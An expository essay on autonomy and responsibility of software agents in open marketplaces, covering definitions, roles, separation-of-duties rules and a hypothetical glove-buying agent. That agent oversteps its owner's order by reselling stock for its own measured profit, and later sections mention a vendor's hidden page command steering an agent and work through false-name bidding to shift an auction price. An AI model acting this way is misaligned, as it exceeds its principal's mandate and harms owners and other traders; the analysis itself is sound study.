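# Limits on the autonomy of software agents in open systems, and who is responsible for what they do

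## Software agents, open systems and the kinds of responsibility

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone by choosing its own actions, without that person approving each one. Some agents bid in online auctions or trade shares. A newer kind runs on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own and can also issue commands to other software. Such an agent can take a request in plain words, look for a product, write to vendors and pay. Many agents operate in open systems, which strangers can join with programs whose inner workings outsiders don't know. An agent there may change what it is doing. For example, a program assigned to buy may start selling because that raises the profit it measures. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and lawyers have all studied when to restrict this freedom and who is responsible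 for its use, but they have not always meant the same things by "agent", "autonomy" and "responsibility".

### Agents, owners, designers and platforms

Researchers in the 1990s disagreed about how much a program has to do before it counts as an agent. In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser proposed a formal definition meant to exclude ordinary programs, under which an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda". Huhns and Stephens, in *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, required only an active object that can perceive, reason and act. In *Agent Technology*, a roadmap for the European research network AgentLink, Luck, McBurney and Preist (2003) also included the environment, defining an agent as a computer system that can act flexibly and autonomously in open and unpredictable conditions.

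None of these wordings mentions the person the agent works for, who can hardly be left out of questions of responsibility. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* includes in its idea of an agent that people deploy it to carry out tasks on their behalf, which is why the definition above contains the words "for someone". "Choosing" in that definition means only that the program selects among several possible actions by some procedure, and it implies nothing about a mind.

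The owner of an agent is the person or firm on whose behalf it acts, called the principal in agency law. Owners in this sense need not own the software, and many rent it by the month. The designer is whoever built the agent. For agents that run on language models, this is often two companies: one develops the model, and the other builds the agent around it, writes its standing instructions and connects it to search, mail and payment. The platform is the open system in which the agent acts, together with the company or body that operates it. If a pharmacy orders its stock on a wholesale marketplace through an agent built by two such companies, four parties are involved besides the seller: the pharmacy, the model's developer, the agent's builder and the marketplace operator.

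"The system" is ambiguous here. Someone who blames "the system" for a bad purchase may mean the marketplace, which let the order through, or the agent, which placed it. The technical literature is also inconsistent, since Luck and colleagues call the single agent a computer system while other writers reserve the word for the whole population of agents. From here on, "the system" means the platform wherever responsibility is at stake.

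### Open and closed systems

An open system lets agents from different builders enter and leave, and its operator does not control their internal workings. In a closed system, one party, or a few working together, builds or vets every agent and can change any of them. The programs that schedule robots in one company's warehouse form a closed system if the company's own engineers wrote them all. A wholesale marketplace is open if any supplier may connect its own agent.

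According to Huhns and Stephens, systems are open because data and programs belong to independent organisations, which keep their information private for competitive reasons, and because the whole is too large and changes too fast for anyone to plan it centrally. The typical multi-agent environment therefore has no central designer, and its agents may be cooperative or self-interested. Huhns and Stephens concede that centralised solutions are generally more efficient, since anything that many machines compute can be moved to a single machine.

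Open systems can still have rules. A platform can require identification, fix the form of messages and refuse orders. Gouaich (2004), in *Requirements for achieving software agents autonomy and defining their responsibility*, described a deployment environment that itself carries the rules of the agent society, so that it can guarantee an interaction protocol without prescribing the agents' architecture. However, the operator of an open system cannot look inside an agent or rewrite it.

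In 2003 most working systems were closed. Luck and colleagues expected open ones in particular fields, such as electronic commerce, by about 2006 to 2008, and fully open ones across fields from 2009 or so. They also said that existing methods did not deal adequately with trust, accountability or recovery from failure among agents from different makers. The dates look optimistic now. Competing firms' trading programs did fill stock exchanges, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) still described a general economy of agents as on its way, and counted new standards for connecting agents to one another and to tools among the signs of it. In one of its examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday lodging for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment from the other, so an agent told to book a room ends up with income that it can spend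 on its user's other requests.

Tomašev and colleagues sort agent economies by permeability, meaning how much events inside and outside the economy can affect each other. Permeability differs from openness, since a trading game with play money could admit anyone's agent and still have no effect on the outside world.

### Autonomous from whom, and about what

The University of Queensland describes an autonomous system, in engineering, as one that can sense its surroundings and act towards certain goals without real-time interaction with a human operator. A system may be autonomous in some of its functions and not in others, so "is it autonomous?" is an incomplete question. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) had already made this point by calling autonomy a relational concept. *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems* (Carabelea, Boissier and Florea, 2004)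 reviewed the forms of autonomy in the literature and proposed a definition in which agent X is autonomous with respect to Y for matter p in context C when Y does not impose X's behaviour on that matter in that context. A purchasing agent might be autonomous with respect to its owner when choosing a vendor in an ordinary week, but have no autonomy over the price ceiling.

Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, found the definition useful but complained that "context", "imposed" and the matter p are all vague. Their replacement is about data. Let agent A compute from a set of sources E, which may include the owner's instructions, messages from other agents, price lists and norms. Then:

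- agent B controls A in that setting if B can write to every source in E;
- A is relatively autonomous if no single agent can do that;
- A is absolutely autonomous if no group of agents can do it even together.

In a closed system, every source depends in some way on the agents inside, so no single agent can be absolutely autonomous. The idea of absolute autonomy is useful only in open systems, where some data come from outside.

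The formal test is more precise, but it counts sources and ignores their weight. Suppose a purchasing agent reads its owner's order and ten vendors' web pages, and one vendor hides a command on its page that the agent obeys. That vendor writes only one of these eleven sources, so by the formal test it does not control the agent, even though it decided the purchase. The vaguer word "imposed" in the definition by Carabelea and colleagues seems a better guide to who steered an agent.

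Castelfranchi distinguished an agent's executive autonomy from its owner, which is freedom over the means to a given goal, from the stronger motivational autonomy, which is freedom over the goals themselves. How much of either an agent has depends largely on what the owner delegated, so Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* derives levels of autonomy from levels of delegation. Their *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption* adds that the contractor (the party that receives the task) may narrow or widen the delegation on its own initiative. Some of the resulting conflicts are "collaborative", meaning that the contractor oversteps because it is trying to help more than the client wanted. An agent can therefore overstep without having aims hostile to its owner, as when an assistant told to book a train also books a hotel.

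An agent's autonomy from its designer depends on what it does once it is running. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Autonomy*, report the roboticist Luc Steels's view that an autonomous system must be able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. By that standard, traditional AI programs and most robots of the time were not autonomous, because they remained under their designers' control. Luck and d'Inverno themselves emphasise where goals come from. In their theory, an autonomous agent generates goals from motivations, which are standing preferences that describe no particular state of affairs. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. A trading program told to buy fifty reams of paper has a goal. If it is instead built to prefer a higher local profit, meaning the gain as measured by its own objective, it has something closer to a motivation, from which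 it may derive the goal of selling paper although nobody gave it that goal. Designers still have a good deal of influence under this theory, because they can choose the motivations.

What an agent needs from others limits its autonomy. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, treat an agent as autonomous from others with respect to a particular resource and goal. If it lacks the resource, it depends on whoever has it. They add that acting within a group takes away some autonomy and may give some back. For example, an agent that joins a marketplace accepts its procedures and gains access to many suppliers. An agent must also assume that others are autonomous. Nowostawski and Purvis describe a school of research that shifted from building autonomy into agents to dealing with unfamiliar agents whose behaviour one cannot dictate, which is the normal situation in an open system.

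Castelfranchi and Falcone include norm autonomy among the kinds of autonomy they distinguish. Nowostawski and Purvis interpret it computationally, treating a norm, or rule of the system, as one source of data among several that can influence an agent's behaviour but not dictate it. An agent with norm autonomy can therefore break a written rule, so anyone who wants to be certain that it will not must make the forbidden act impossible.

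An agent's local autonomy is its power to decide by its own goals and the information it has, without asking its owner or the platform. This autonomy consists of separate permissions and dependences, so an agent can have more of it in relation to one party than to another.

### A thermostat, a proxy bidder and a purchasing agent

Three examples help to distinguish autonomy from related concepts. The first is an ordinary thermostat. The second is a proxy bidder, a program on an auction site. A bidder gives it a secret maximum, and it outbids each rival by the smallest permitted step until it wins or reaches that maximum. The third is a purchasing agent that runs on a language model and has a goal stated in words, a budget and access to several shops.

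The thermostat, the proxy bidder and the purchasing agent all operate automatically. Nowostawski and Purvis warn against confusing this with autonomy, which would make the thermostat as autonomous as the purchasing agent. By Steels's criterion, the thermostat and the proxy bidder are not autonomous, because each applies a fixed rule without adapting it. Under the less strict relational definition, the proxy bidder is autonomous with respect to its owner, but only for the timing and size of each bid, so it barely qualifies as a software agent. The purchasing agent may decide which shops to visit, what to write to them and what counts as a good enough substitute. It can change its plan because of something it read a minute ago, even if its designer has not altered the underlying model for months.

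Unpredictability is harder to separate from autonomy, and some deny that the two should be separated. Nowostawski and Purvis hold that a process has no autonomy for an observer who can fully predict it. They compare a thermostat, which nobody can predict exactly but which operates in a simple environment that it largely controls, with a bacterium, which has to cope with surroundings it does not control. The trouble with this view is that an agent's autonomy then depends on who is observing it. A rival cannot foresee the proxy bidder's next bid, but its owner, who knows the maximum, can foresee its reply to any bid. A program that ordered goods at random would be hard to predict but would pursue no goal. An owner may also know that an agent always picks the cheapest offer and still have left the choice to it. Unpredictability still matters to responsibility, because people usually blame one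 another for what they could have foreseen. A harm that no one foresaw or controlled well enough to deserve blame leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Moral philosophy uses "autonomy" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a person's autonomy as governing oneself by considerations and desires that are not simply imposed from outside. The thermostat's setting and the proxy bidder's maximum are imposed from outside. The purchasing agent is easier to compare to a person because it can write out reasons for its choices, but the aims behind those reasons come from its designer's training and its owner's request. Even an agent that generates its own goals in Luck and d'Inverno's sense does so from motivations that somebody built in. People do not choose their upbringing either, so this does not by itself prove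 that no program could ever be morally autonomous. It does show that an engineer can call an agent autonomous without claiming that it is morally autonomous. When applied to a purchasing agent, the term identifies who leaves which decisions to it but does not settle who is to blame for them.

### Degrees of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels of autonomy for present-day agents, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps. At the approver level, the agent acts by itself and asks the user only for consent to certain steps. An observer can do little more than watch the agent and stop it. An agent at the operator level scarcely meets the definition of a software agent.

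The scale rests on the claim that autonomy is a design decision, and this matters more for responsibility than the number of steps. Autonomy is a design decision in the sense that a developer can build an agent that asks before every payment or one that never asks, with the same capabilities and in the same environment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring autonomy separately from capability, whereas the usual benchmarks measure only how accurately an agent completes tasks alone. If this is right, a designer cannot excuse a lack of checks by pointing to how capable the model had become. The scale covers only the agent's relation to its user, and does not measure how free the agent is of its designer, other agents or the platform's rules. An agent whose user only observes may still be tightly bound by a marketplace that rejects most of what it tries.

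Numbers are harder to come by than levels. Engineers have used the time for which an observer can ignore a machine while it goes on working productively. For a spacecraft or a cleaning robot that is informative. Software spoils the measure, because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, autonomous AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and human oversight in real time will then often be impossible. Ten minutes without supervision may contain one purchase or a year's worth. Another proposal counts messages:

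autonomy = 1 − (messages that the agent must obey or answer) / (all messages it receives)

An agent that receives 200 messages, 10 of them binding orders from its owner, scores 0.95. If the market gets busier and the agent receives 2,000 messages, including the same 10 orders, its score rises to 0.995, although its owner has delegated nothing more to it. Knowing which decisions the agent could make without asking is more useful than either score for determining who is responsible for an act.

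### Three kinds of responsibility

People have asked who is responsible for what a software agent does for about as long as there has been commercial interest in such programs. In 1996 Hyacinth Nwana of BT Laboratories surveyed the field (Nwana (1996), in *Software Agents*) and raised several social and legal questions in the closing section, *Some General Issues and the Future of Agents*. He asked how people would feel if they came home to find that their agent had negotiated and bought a used car for them, and what would stop an agent from running up a huge credit card bill. He also asked who would be liable if an agent that a user had bought off the shelf and customised gave bad advice to other agents: the company that wrote it, the user, or both. Nwana expected new legislation but thought the matter would become critical only in the medium to long term. By 2003 lawyers and computer scientists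 were studying the problem in the ALIAS project. They examined scenarios ranging from grocery shopping and a chemicals market to hospital automation, and found that the difference between open and closed systems gave them a basis for legal analysis. Their questions, recorded in NLnet's *analysis of legal and technical implications of the use of software agents* (2003), included whether agents are legal entities, who is liable for damage, whether an agent may stay anonymous, and what a system administrator risks by killing an agent on his own machine. They concluded that the legal aspects were neither fully clear nor fully understood. The 2004 volume *Agents and Computational Autonomy* then gathered much of the technical work on autonomy, including papers by Castelfranchi and Falcone and by Carabelea and colleagues.

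Nwana's three questions mix issues that can have different answers. The used car question is about whether a contract binds you, the credit card question is about who bears the financial loss, and the bad advice question is about both who was at fault and who must pay damages.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or owes others an explanation. These overlap but are not the same. A dog's owner who took every reasonable care deserves no blame when the dog breaks a neighbour's window, but still owes the neighbour an explanation and probably an apology.

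Legal responsibility concerns who is bound or liable. A party is bound when the law holds it to an agreement, and liable when the law requires it to compensate for a loss or suffer some other penalty. A party that did nothing wrong can still be bound or liable if there are other reasons to hold it responsible.

Economic responsibility concerns who bears the cost after all payments are made. If a court rules against a firm with no money, the victim still bears the cost. Insurance spreads the cost over everyone who pays premiums, and a seller with enough power over its prices can pass it on to customers.

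A hypothetical example shows how the three kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. A café's agent orders 1,000 crates of cups when the café wanted 100. The software firm that built the agent knew that its latest update sometimes added a zero, but released it anyway. The country's law holds the café to the order. The marketplace wants to keep the café as a customer, so it takes the surplus crates and refunds their price from its own funds. Most people would blame the software firm, but the café was legally bound by the order and the marketplace bore the loss, which it may later recover by raising its fees.

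Some multi-agent research uses "responsibility" in a fourth, more technical sense. For Gouaich, an agent's responsibility is its conformity to the rules of its environment. This has the advantage that a platform can check it automatically. But an agent can follow every rule of a marketplace and do harm that the rule-makers did not foresee, and the injured party will still want to know who must answer for it and who must pay.

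### The glove case

In a hypothetical case, a clinic tells its purchasing agent to buy 100 boxes of gloves at up to $10 each on a marketplace where other clinics also buy.

In version A, only 100 boxes are left at $8, and the next ones cost $15. The agent buys all 100, then registers as a seller and sells 60 of them to a second clinic at $14 each.

In version B, 160 boxes are left at $8 each. The agent buys all of them, keeps 100 for its owner and sells 60 to the second clinic at $14 each.

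## Roles, and what changing one involves

In both versions of the glove case, the agent starts as a buyer and ends as a seller. The program, its owner and its instructions stay the same, and only its role changes. A role is a position in a system with its own information, goals, permissions and duties. Researchers took the idea from human organisations, where a job description can stay the same when someone new takes the job. Roles suit open systems because an operator can write down what any buyer must do without knowing which agents will join.

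### What a role consists of

Dastani, van Riemsdijk, Hulstijn, Dignum and Meyer define a role as a triple:

role = ⟨information, objectives, norms⟩

An agent receives the role's information when it takes on the role, and the objectives are what it should achieve in that role. Each norm requires or forbids something under a given condition. A buyer at an auction might receive the list of lots, have the objective of acquiring one, and be subject to the norm "if you win a lot, pay for it".

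The triple contains nothing about the agent's inner workings or its reasons for wanting the role. The marketplace gives the same buyer role to an agent whose owner needs gloves and to one that expects gloves to cost more tomorrow.

Dastani and colleagues describe the changes an agent can go through with four operations:

- **enact**: the agent takes on a role;
- **activate**: it starts acting from a role that it holds;
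- **deactivate**: it stops acting from the role but keeps it;
- **deact**: it gives the role up.

Holding a role differs from acting in it. An office worker who is also the fire warden holds the warden role all year but acts in it for perhaps ten minutes.

An agent in this model may hold several roles, but only one is active at a time, so the agent never has to weigh the objectives of two roles when choosing an action. This is a strong assumption for software, since a trading program can bid in one auction and sell in another within the same second.

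The model also tests whether two roles are consistent, meaning that an agent could take on both without contradiction. The result depends on how narrowly the operator defines the roles. For example, selling one table is compatible with buying another, but selling a table is hard to reconcile with bidding for it, because the seller wants a high price, the bidder wants a low one, and an agent in both roles can bid merely to push up what others pay.

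### Selling one table to buy another

The example that Dastani and colleagues use is an agent that wants a modern table and has to sell an antique one to pay for it. It visits an auction house, where it passes through registration, the auction and payment, and is at different times a customer, a seller and a buyer. In terms of the four operations, the visit can run like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Roles it then holds | Active role |
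|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | enacts and activates customer | customer | customer |
| Auction, antique table | deactivates customer; enacts and activates seller | customer, seller | seller |
| Antique table sold | deactivates and deacts seller | customer | none |
| Auction, modern table | enacts and activates buyer | customer, buyer | buyer |
| Payment | deactivates and deacts buyer; activates customer | customer | customer |
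| Exit | deactivates and deacts customer | none | none |

The agent's own goal, to get the modern table, is the same in every row. Becoming a seller was a step towards that goal, so an agent can change roles and still do what its owner wanted. The glove agent also switched from buying to selling, but its owner had asked only for gloves, and selling them did not help the owner get them.

The last row is less simple than it looks, because an agent cannot end its customer role just by deciding to. A customer may not leave without paying, and the auction house has to accept that the account is settled. Entering also takes both parties, since the house must register the agent, but if the house refuses, usually nobody loses money. If an agent could drop a role on its own, it could win the modern table, deact the buyer and customer roles, and claim that the norm about paying no longer applied to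 it. Dastani and colleagues acknowledge this but set it aside in their formal model, where only the agent's side of the change counts.

Almost a decade later the question was still open. Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, suggest that an agent leaving a role can be released from promises whose conditions have not yet been met. They find promises already due "more tricky". If a reviewer has not delivered a review when the review period closes, the role ends too, and they ask whether the reviewer has broken a commitment. In a marketplace, obligations should probably survive the role, so that a seller that has taken money for gloves still owes them after it deregisters.

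### When two roles conflict

Günay and Yolum treat a role as a set of commitments, together with the conditions that switch the role on and off. They write a commitment as C(x, y, q, p), which means that agent x owes it to agent y to bring about p if q holds. Their running example is an academic conference. A member of the programme committee has these two commitments to its chair:

C(member, chair, paper assigned, paper reviewed)

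C(member, chair, author is a colleague, paper not reviewed)

Two commitments of the same agent conflict if their conditions can hold together and the outcomes they require contradict each other. A committee member's commitments to review every paper the chair assigns and to review no paper by a colleague conflict in this way. If the chair assigns a colleague's paper, the member must break one of them. A role that contains such a pair is incoherent. The designer can easily repair this role by limiting the first commitment to papers whose authors are not colleagues. In other cases, rewording doesn't help because one of the commitments belongs in another role.

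The same test works between roles. A chair must see who wrote each paper in order to assign reviewers, but a committee member in a blind review must not. Günay and Yolum call such roles mutually exclusive, meaning that one agent should not hold both at once. An agent can be both an author and a committee member if the designer states that the duty to review an assigned paper overrides the rule against authors reading other people's submissions.

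By this test, the buyer and seller roles in an ordinary marketplace do not conflict. A buyer must pay for what it orders and a seller must deliver what it sells, and one agent can do both. A rule that keeps the roles apart therefore needs a reason other than contradictory duties.

Whether anyone can run such tests in advance depends on how open the system is. In a closed system, the designers write both the roles and the agents, so they can decide beforehand which agent will take which roles, look for conflicts, and change whichever side is easier to change. The operator of an open system has only its own role descriptions. It can compare these with one another before the first agent arrives, as Günay and Yolum recommend, but it does not know an agent's goals, which roles the agent will ask for, or what the agent has promised to people outside the system.

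Limited resources can also cause problems, even when the roles themselves don't conflict. A reviewer with time for three papers may receive five because there were more submissions than expected. A professor may have to give a lecture at the same time as a conference talk, although nothing in the job description makes lecturing and travelling incompatible. Günay and Yolum call a set of commitments infeasible if no possible course of events fulfils all of them. Infeasibility usually becomes apparent only while the system is running.

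The two versions of the glove case differ in this respect. In version A, the agent owes its owner every box it has bought, so it can supply the second clinic only by leaving its owner short, and replacements cost more than the owner's limit. In version B, it has enough for both clinics. The marketplace cannot detect the difference, because the order for 100 boxes is an instruction from the owner and is not part of the buyer or seller role.

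An agent with infeasible commitments may delegate one of them to another agent that has the ability and the resources, or make up for a broken one later, as the professor does by scheduling another lecture. If it can do neither, it needs an order of preference among its commitments, which the designer can write into the role. The glove agent had no such order, or had one that ranked a sale at $14 above its owner's stock. It also could not compensate its owner with new boxes unless the owner first raised the price limit.

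### Two rules for keeping roles apart

*Designing Institutional Multi-Agent Systems* (Sierra, Thangarajah and colleagues) sets out a method for building electronic institutions, which are software environments that fix the rules by which agents interact but not how the agents work internally. Agents interact in scenes, which are conversations with a set protocol, such as an auction in which every bid must exceed the last. They move between scenes through transitions, and the designer can specify that an agent changes role as it passes through one. The visit to the auction house would fit this scheme well, with registration, auction and payment as its scenes.

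Electronic institutions divide roles into internal and external ones. Internal roles are for staff agents, the counterpart of employees, and outside agents can never take them. If the auctioneer's role is internal, a visiting agent may change from seller to buyer but cannot become the auctioneer. This restriction matters because an auctioneer who was also a bidder could decide when the bidding closed.

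The designer can choose between two rules for separating external roles, which Sierra and colleagues illustrate with buyers and sellers. Dynamic separation of duties prevents an agent from acting as buyer and seller at the same time. Static separation is stricter and prevents it from playing both roles in the institution, even at different times. Both rules come from the security of business software, where the classic case is a firm that does not let one employee both approve purchases and pay the bills, so that two people would have to conspire to defraud it.

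The dynamic rule allows everything the glove agent did. It can buy the boxes, give up the buyer role, register as a seller and sell 60 of them. In version A it may then become a buyer again and look for replacements. The rule would stop it only if it tried to sell while still a buyer.

"At the same time" also needs a definition. In the model of Dastani and colleagues, an agent has only one active role at a time. If the rule counts only active roles, an agent built on this model can never break it, however quickly it switches roles. The rule restricts such an agent only if it also counts roles that the agent holds but is not acting in.

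The static rule stops the sale in both versions, even version B, where the owner gets all its gloves. It would also have stopped the agent with the antique table, which had to be a seller before it could afford to be a buyer. The rule applies only within one institution, so the glove agent could take its 60 boxes to another marketplace and register there as a seller, having never sold anything on the first.

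A platform could choose something in between by making an agent's rights depend on its history. The Chinese Wall policy, designed for advisers who work for competing firms, lets an adviser choose any first client but then bars access to the files of that client's competitors. A marketplace could adapt this by product, so that an agent that has bought gloves may sell chairs but not gloves. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) point out that the Chinese Wall and dynamic separation both require rights to change while the system is in use, to prevent an unauthorised action. The operator then needs more than a fixed list of who may do what, because it has to record what each agent has done and check that record before granting the next role.

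An agent's history matters because the agent keeps the information it gained in a role after giving that role up. A buyer that has asked twenty suppliers for quotations still has their prices when it starts to sell. The platform can take back permissions, but it cannot delete information from somebody else's program.

An owner can get around all of these rules by registering twice. The clinic could open one account that only buys and another that only sells, and each would have a clean record. It could do this with two agents or with one agent that uses both accounts. Bidders can use the same method to enter extra bids under another name, which economists call false-name bidding. Separation of duties works inside a company because the personnel department knows that each login belongs to one employee. An open marketplace has no personnel department, so its separation rules depend on how well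 it checks who is behind each account.

### Role, identity, capability and permission

The second account shows why a role differs from an identity. An identity specifies which party the platform is dealing with, while a role is the position that party holds. One identity can hold several roles in turn, as in the auction house, and thousands of identities can hold the role of buyer.

A capability is something an agent can do. Some designs for open organisations have a gatekeeper that asks each applicant whether it has the capabilities a role requires, and rejects it if it doesn't. A robot that cannot recognise colours, for instance, would be no use as a searcher for coloured blocks. This check does little to keep a competent agent out of an unwanted role. An agent that runs on a language model can usually write an offer to sell as easily as an order to buy. The glove agent could probably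 sell from the moment its owner switched it on.

At that point it lacked permission, which is the platform's approval of a particular action, such as posting an offer. A role typically includes several permissions, and different roles may share some of them. For example, buyers and sellers can both read the price list. But a role also includes objectives and duties. If a marketplace withdraws a seller's permission to post offers, the seller still has to deliver what it has already sold.

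A market maker stands ready to both buy and sell the same thing. It might offer to pay $9.90 for a box of gloves and to sell one for $10.10. If the platform classes the market maker as both a buyer and a seller, both separation rules forbid this. If the platform instead defines a separate role of market maker, with permission to trade on both sides and perhaps a duty to keep quoting prices in bad weeks, the agent holds a single role and never changes it. The trades are identical in both cases, so counting an agent's purchases and sales is not enough to tell whether it has changed role without also knowing which roles the platform has defined.

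A reseller buys first and sells later, usually on its own account. The dynamic rule allows this, while the static rule makes it impossible on that marketplace. From the marketplace's perspective, the glove agent in version B is a reseller. It was effectively one already when it ordered more boxes than its owner needed, although it held only the buyer role then. A rule that applies when an agent registers as a seller therefore takes effect after the agent has decided to resell and the 60 extra boxes have left the shelf. The glove agent differs from an ordinary reseller because its owner never asked it to resell, which is a difference in its instructions, not its role on the platform.

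A broker arranges trades between other people and need not buy or sell anything itself. Neither separation rule would restrict an agent whose only role is broker, but such an agent can still have serious conflicts. Suppose one clinic engages a broker to sell boxes of gloves for at least $12 each, and another engages the same broker to get it those boxes for at most $10 each. Written as commitments, the two instructions require incompatible prices for one sale, within a single role. The conflict comes from having two clients, which is why the law imposes a duty of loyalty on brokers. To prevent it, a platform would have to limit whom a broker may serve in the same transaction.

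## Why a profitable change of role may be worth forbidding

By its own accounts, the glove agent earns $360 in both versions of the case, because it sells 60 boxes for $6 more than it paid for each. Whether anyone should have stopped it depends largely on where the $360 came from. The argument for restriction has three premises:

1. Software agents pursue local profit.
2. Some changes of role raise an agent's local profit at someone else's expense.
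3. The people who lose by such a change cannot easily detect it or allow for it in the prices they accept.

The conclusion is that someone should restrict those changes. This follows only if a restriction would prevent more harm than it causes, a fourth premise that is easy to leave unstated. Most of the opposing case is about this premise, but the other three need qualifying too.

### Who gains and who loses in the glove case

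In version A, the owner still needs the 60 boxes its agent sold, so it has to raise its price limit and buy replacements at $15. The owner takes in $840 from the sale and spends $900 on replacements, which leaves it $60 worse off than if the agent had bought the gloves and stopped. The second clinic would otherwise have paid $15 a box, so it saves $60.

In version B, the second clinic could have bought its 60 boxes for $480 if the agent had left them on the shelf. Instead it pays $840, and the extra $360 goes to the owner.

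| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit the agent books | +$360 | +$360 |
| Owner | −$60 | +$360 |
| Second clinic | +$60 | −$360 |
| Both clinics together | $0 | $0 |

These figures assume that both clinics end up with all the gloves they want. If the owner in version A cannot find replacements in time, it may have to cancel appointments and could lose far more than $60.

In version A, the agent mistakenly valued each box at the $8 it had paid instead of the $15 a replacement would cost. At replacement cost, each sale loses $1, which adds up to the owner's actual loss of $60. A designer could remove the problem by having the agent's objective use replacement cost. The same correction does nothing in version B, where nobody has to replace the spare boxes. There the agent measures its owner's gain correctly, but the loss falls on a clinic that its objective leaves out.

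Protecting owners and protecting third parties are therefore separate reasons for restriction, and a measure that achieves one may be useless for the other. For example, an owner that had to approve each sale could protect itself in version A, but it would probably approve the sale in version B, leaving third parties unprotected.

Neither version makes the two clinics poorer as a pair, so anyone who cares only about the total has no reason yet to object. They would have a reason if the higher price changed how much people buy. Suppose the second clinic in version B can afford only 40 boxes at $14. Twenty boxes then sit in the first clinic's storeroom, benefiting nobody, while the second clinic runs short of gloves it would have bought at $8.

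### Do agents pursue local profit?

Rasmusson and Janson (1999), in *Agents, self-interest and electronic markets*, argued that agents in open systems will necessarily be self-interested, by which they meant loyal to their clients' interests. People who build their own agents will make them serve their own interests, and people choosing among ready-made agents will choose on the same basis. If the only agents available serve someone else at the user's expense, people will use them only for tasks where having no agent would be worse.

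This is convincing about what owners want, but it supports a slightly different premise from the one above. An agent that serves its owner faithfully would act as the glove agent does in version B, but not as it does in version A, where local profit conflicts with the owner's good. Version A requires a badly specified objective as well as self-interest. So the first premise covers both loyal agents that harm outsiders and faulty agents that harm their owners.

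Rasmusson and Janson also noticed that much of the research of their day could not have revealed either danger. Designers of computational economies, in which programs trade to allocate computing power or network capacity, usually gave every agent a fixed strategy and a common goal. Sellers typically raised prices with demand by a set formula rather than looking for the most profitable price. When researchers let agents pursue profit in markets for information, the agents could start price wars by undercutting one another.

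### At whose expense, and can they tell?

Almost every purchase leaves someone else worse off. A clinic that buys the last cheap box makes the next clinic pay more, even if it never sells anything. If any loss to someone else justified a restriction, little of any market would remain. The second premise must therefore refer only to losses that the person who suffers them was entitled to have prevented.

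In version A the owner has a clear complaint, because it asked for 100 boxes and its agent sold 60 of them. Version B is harder to judge, because a wholesaler also buys more than it needs and sells the rest at a profit, which most people consider an ordinary business. But a wholesaler usually earns its margin through work such as moving goods, storing them or splitting large lots. The glove agent bought 60 boxes that the second clinic could already have bought, then offered them to that clinic on the same marketplace at a higher price. A marketplace set up to supply clinics cheaply has a good reason to forbid this, and a stronger one than a general commodity exchange, whose members expect one another to speculate.

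How the marketplace allocates scarce goods also matters. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), agents now have shared protocols for using tools, making payments and proving identity, but none of these protocols determines who gets a scarce resource. The glove marketplace fills orders as they arrive, so the quickest agent can take all 160 boxes. If the marketplace had limited each clinic's order, the agent could still have become a seller, but it would have had little to sell.

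The second clinic cannot tell from an offer of gloves at $14 that the same boxes were on the same marketplace at $8 that morning. The owner in version A has a better chance of detecting the change of role because it can count its boxes, but it may not do so until it runs out. Extra accounts make detection harder for everyone. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2005) regard false-name bids in internet auctions as very difficult to detect, since identifying every participant on the internet is virtually impossible.

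People can sometimes protect themselves against a harm that they cannot detect in any single case. Aldridge describes a classic model by Glosten and Milgrom in which a dealer knows that some customers are better informed than it is, but not which ones, so it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices. Suppose a market maker buys gloves at $9.90 and sells them at $10.10, and one trade in ten is with a better-informed agent and costs it 50 cents. Its average loss is 5 cents a trade, which it can recover by quoting $9.85 and $10.15. But the honest customers in the other nine trades then also get a price 5 cents worse. The model supports the claim that allowing for hidden changes of role is costly, and that much of the cost falls on people who had nothing to do with them. The third premise is too strong if it means that nobody can allow for such changes.

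### How a trader on both sides distorts a price

A double auction shows more exactly what an agent can gain by being a buyer and a seller at once. Several buyers submit bids, several sellers submit asks, and an auctioneer works out from the two lists who trades and at what price. In 1992 the economist Preston McAfee published rules under which no trader can gain by misstating its value, provided that each trader has only one identity. If everyone wants to buy or sell a single unit, the rules work as follows:

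1. Rank the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, and pair them off in that order.
2. Find the last pair in which the bid is at least as high as the ask. This pair and all the pairs before it match.
3. Take the average of the bid and the ask in the next pair, the first that does not match.
4. If this average lies between the ask and the bid of the last matching pair, every matching pair trades at that price.
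5. Otherwise, drop the last matching pair. The remaining buyers pay the dropped buyer's bid, the remaining sellers receive the dropped seller's ask, and the auctioneer keeps the difference.

Suppose that buyers bid $9, $8, $7 and $4 and sellers ask $2, $3, $4 and $5. The first three pairs match. The fourth bid and the fourth ask average $4.50, which lies between $4 and $7, so three units trade at $4.50. If the bids and asks are honest, the total gain is $15, which is the three buyers' combined value of $24 minus the three sellers' combined cost of $9.

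The third seller cannot gain by changing its ask. If it asks $4.40 instead of $4, the price stays at $4.50, because the price is the average of the bid and ask from the pair that does not trade. If it asks $4.60, that average no longer lies between the third ask and the third bid, and the auctioneer drops the seller from the trade.

If this seller keeps its honest ask of $4 and uses a second account to bid $4.80 as a buyer, the bids become $9, $8, $7, $4.80 and $4. Three pairs still match, but the first pair that does not match is now the false bid of $4.80 and the ask of $5. Their average is $4.90, so each of the three sellers receives 40 cents more than before, and each of the three buyers pays 40 cents more. The seller runs little risk of having to buy anything, because its false bid is below the only ask still available. A buyer could similarly lower the price to $4.05 by posing as a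 seller who asks $4.10.

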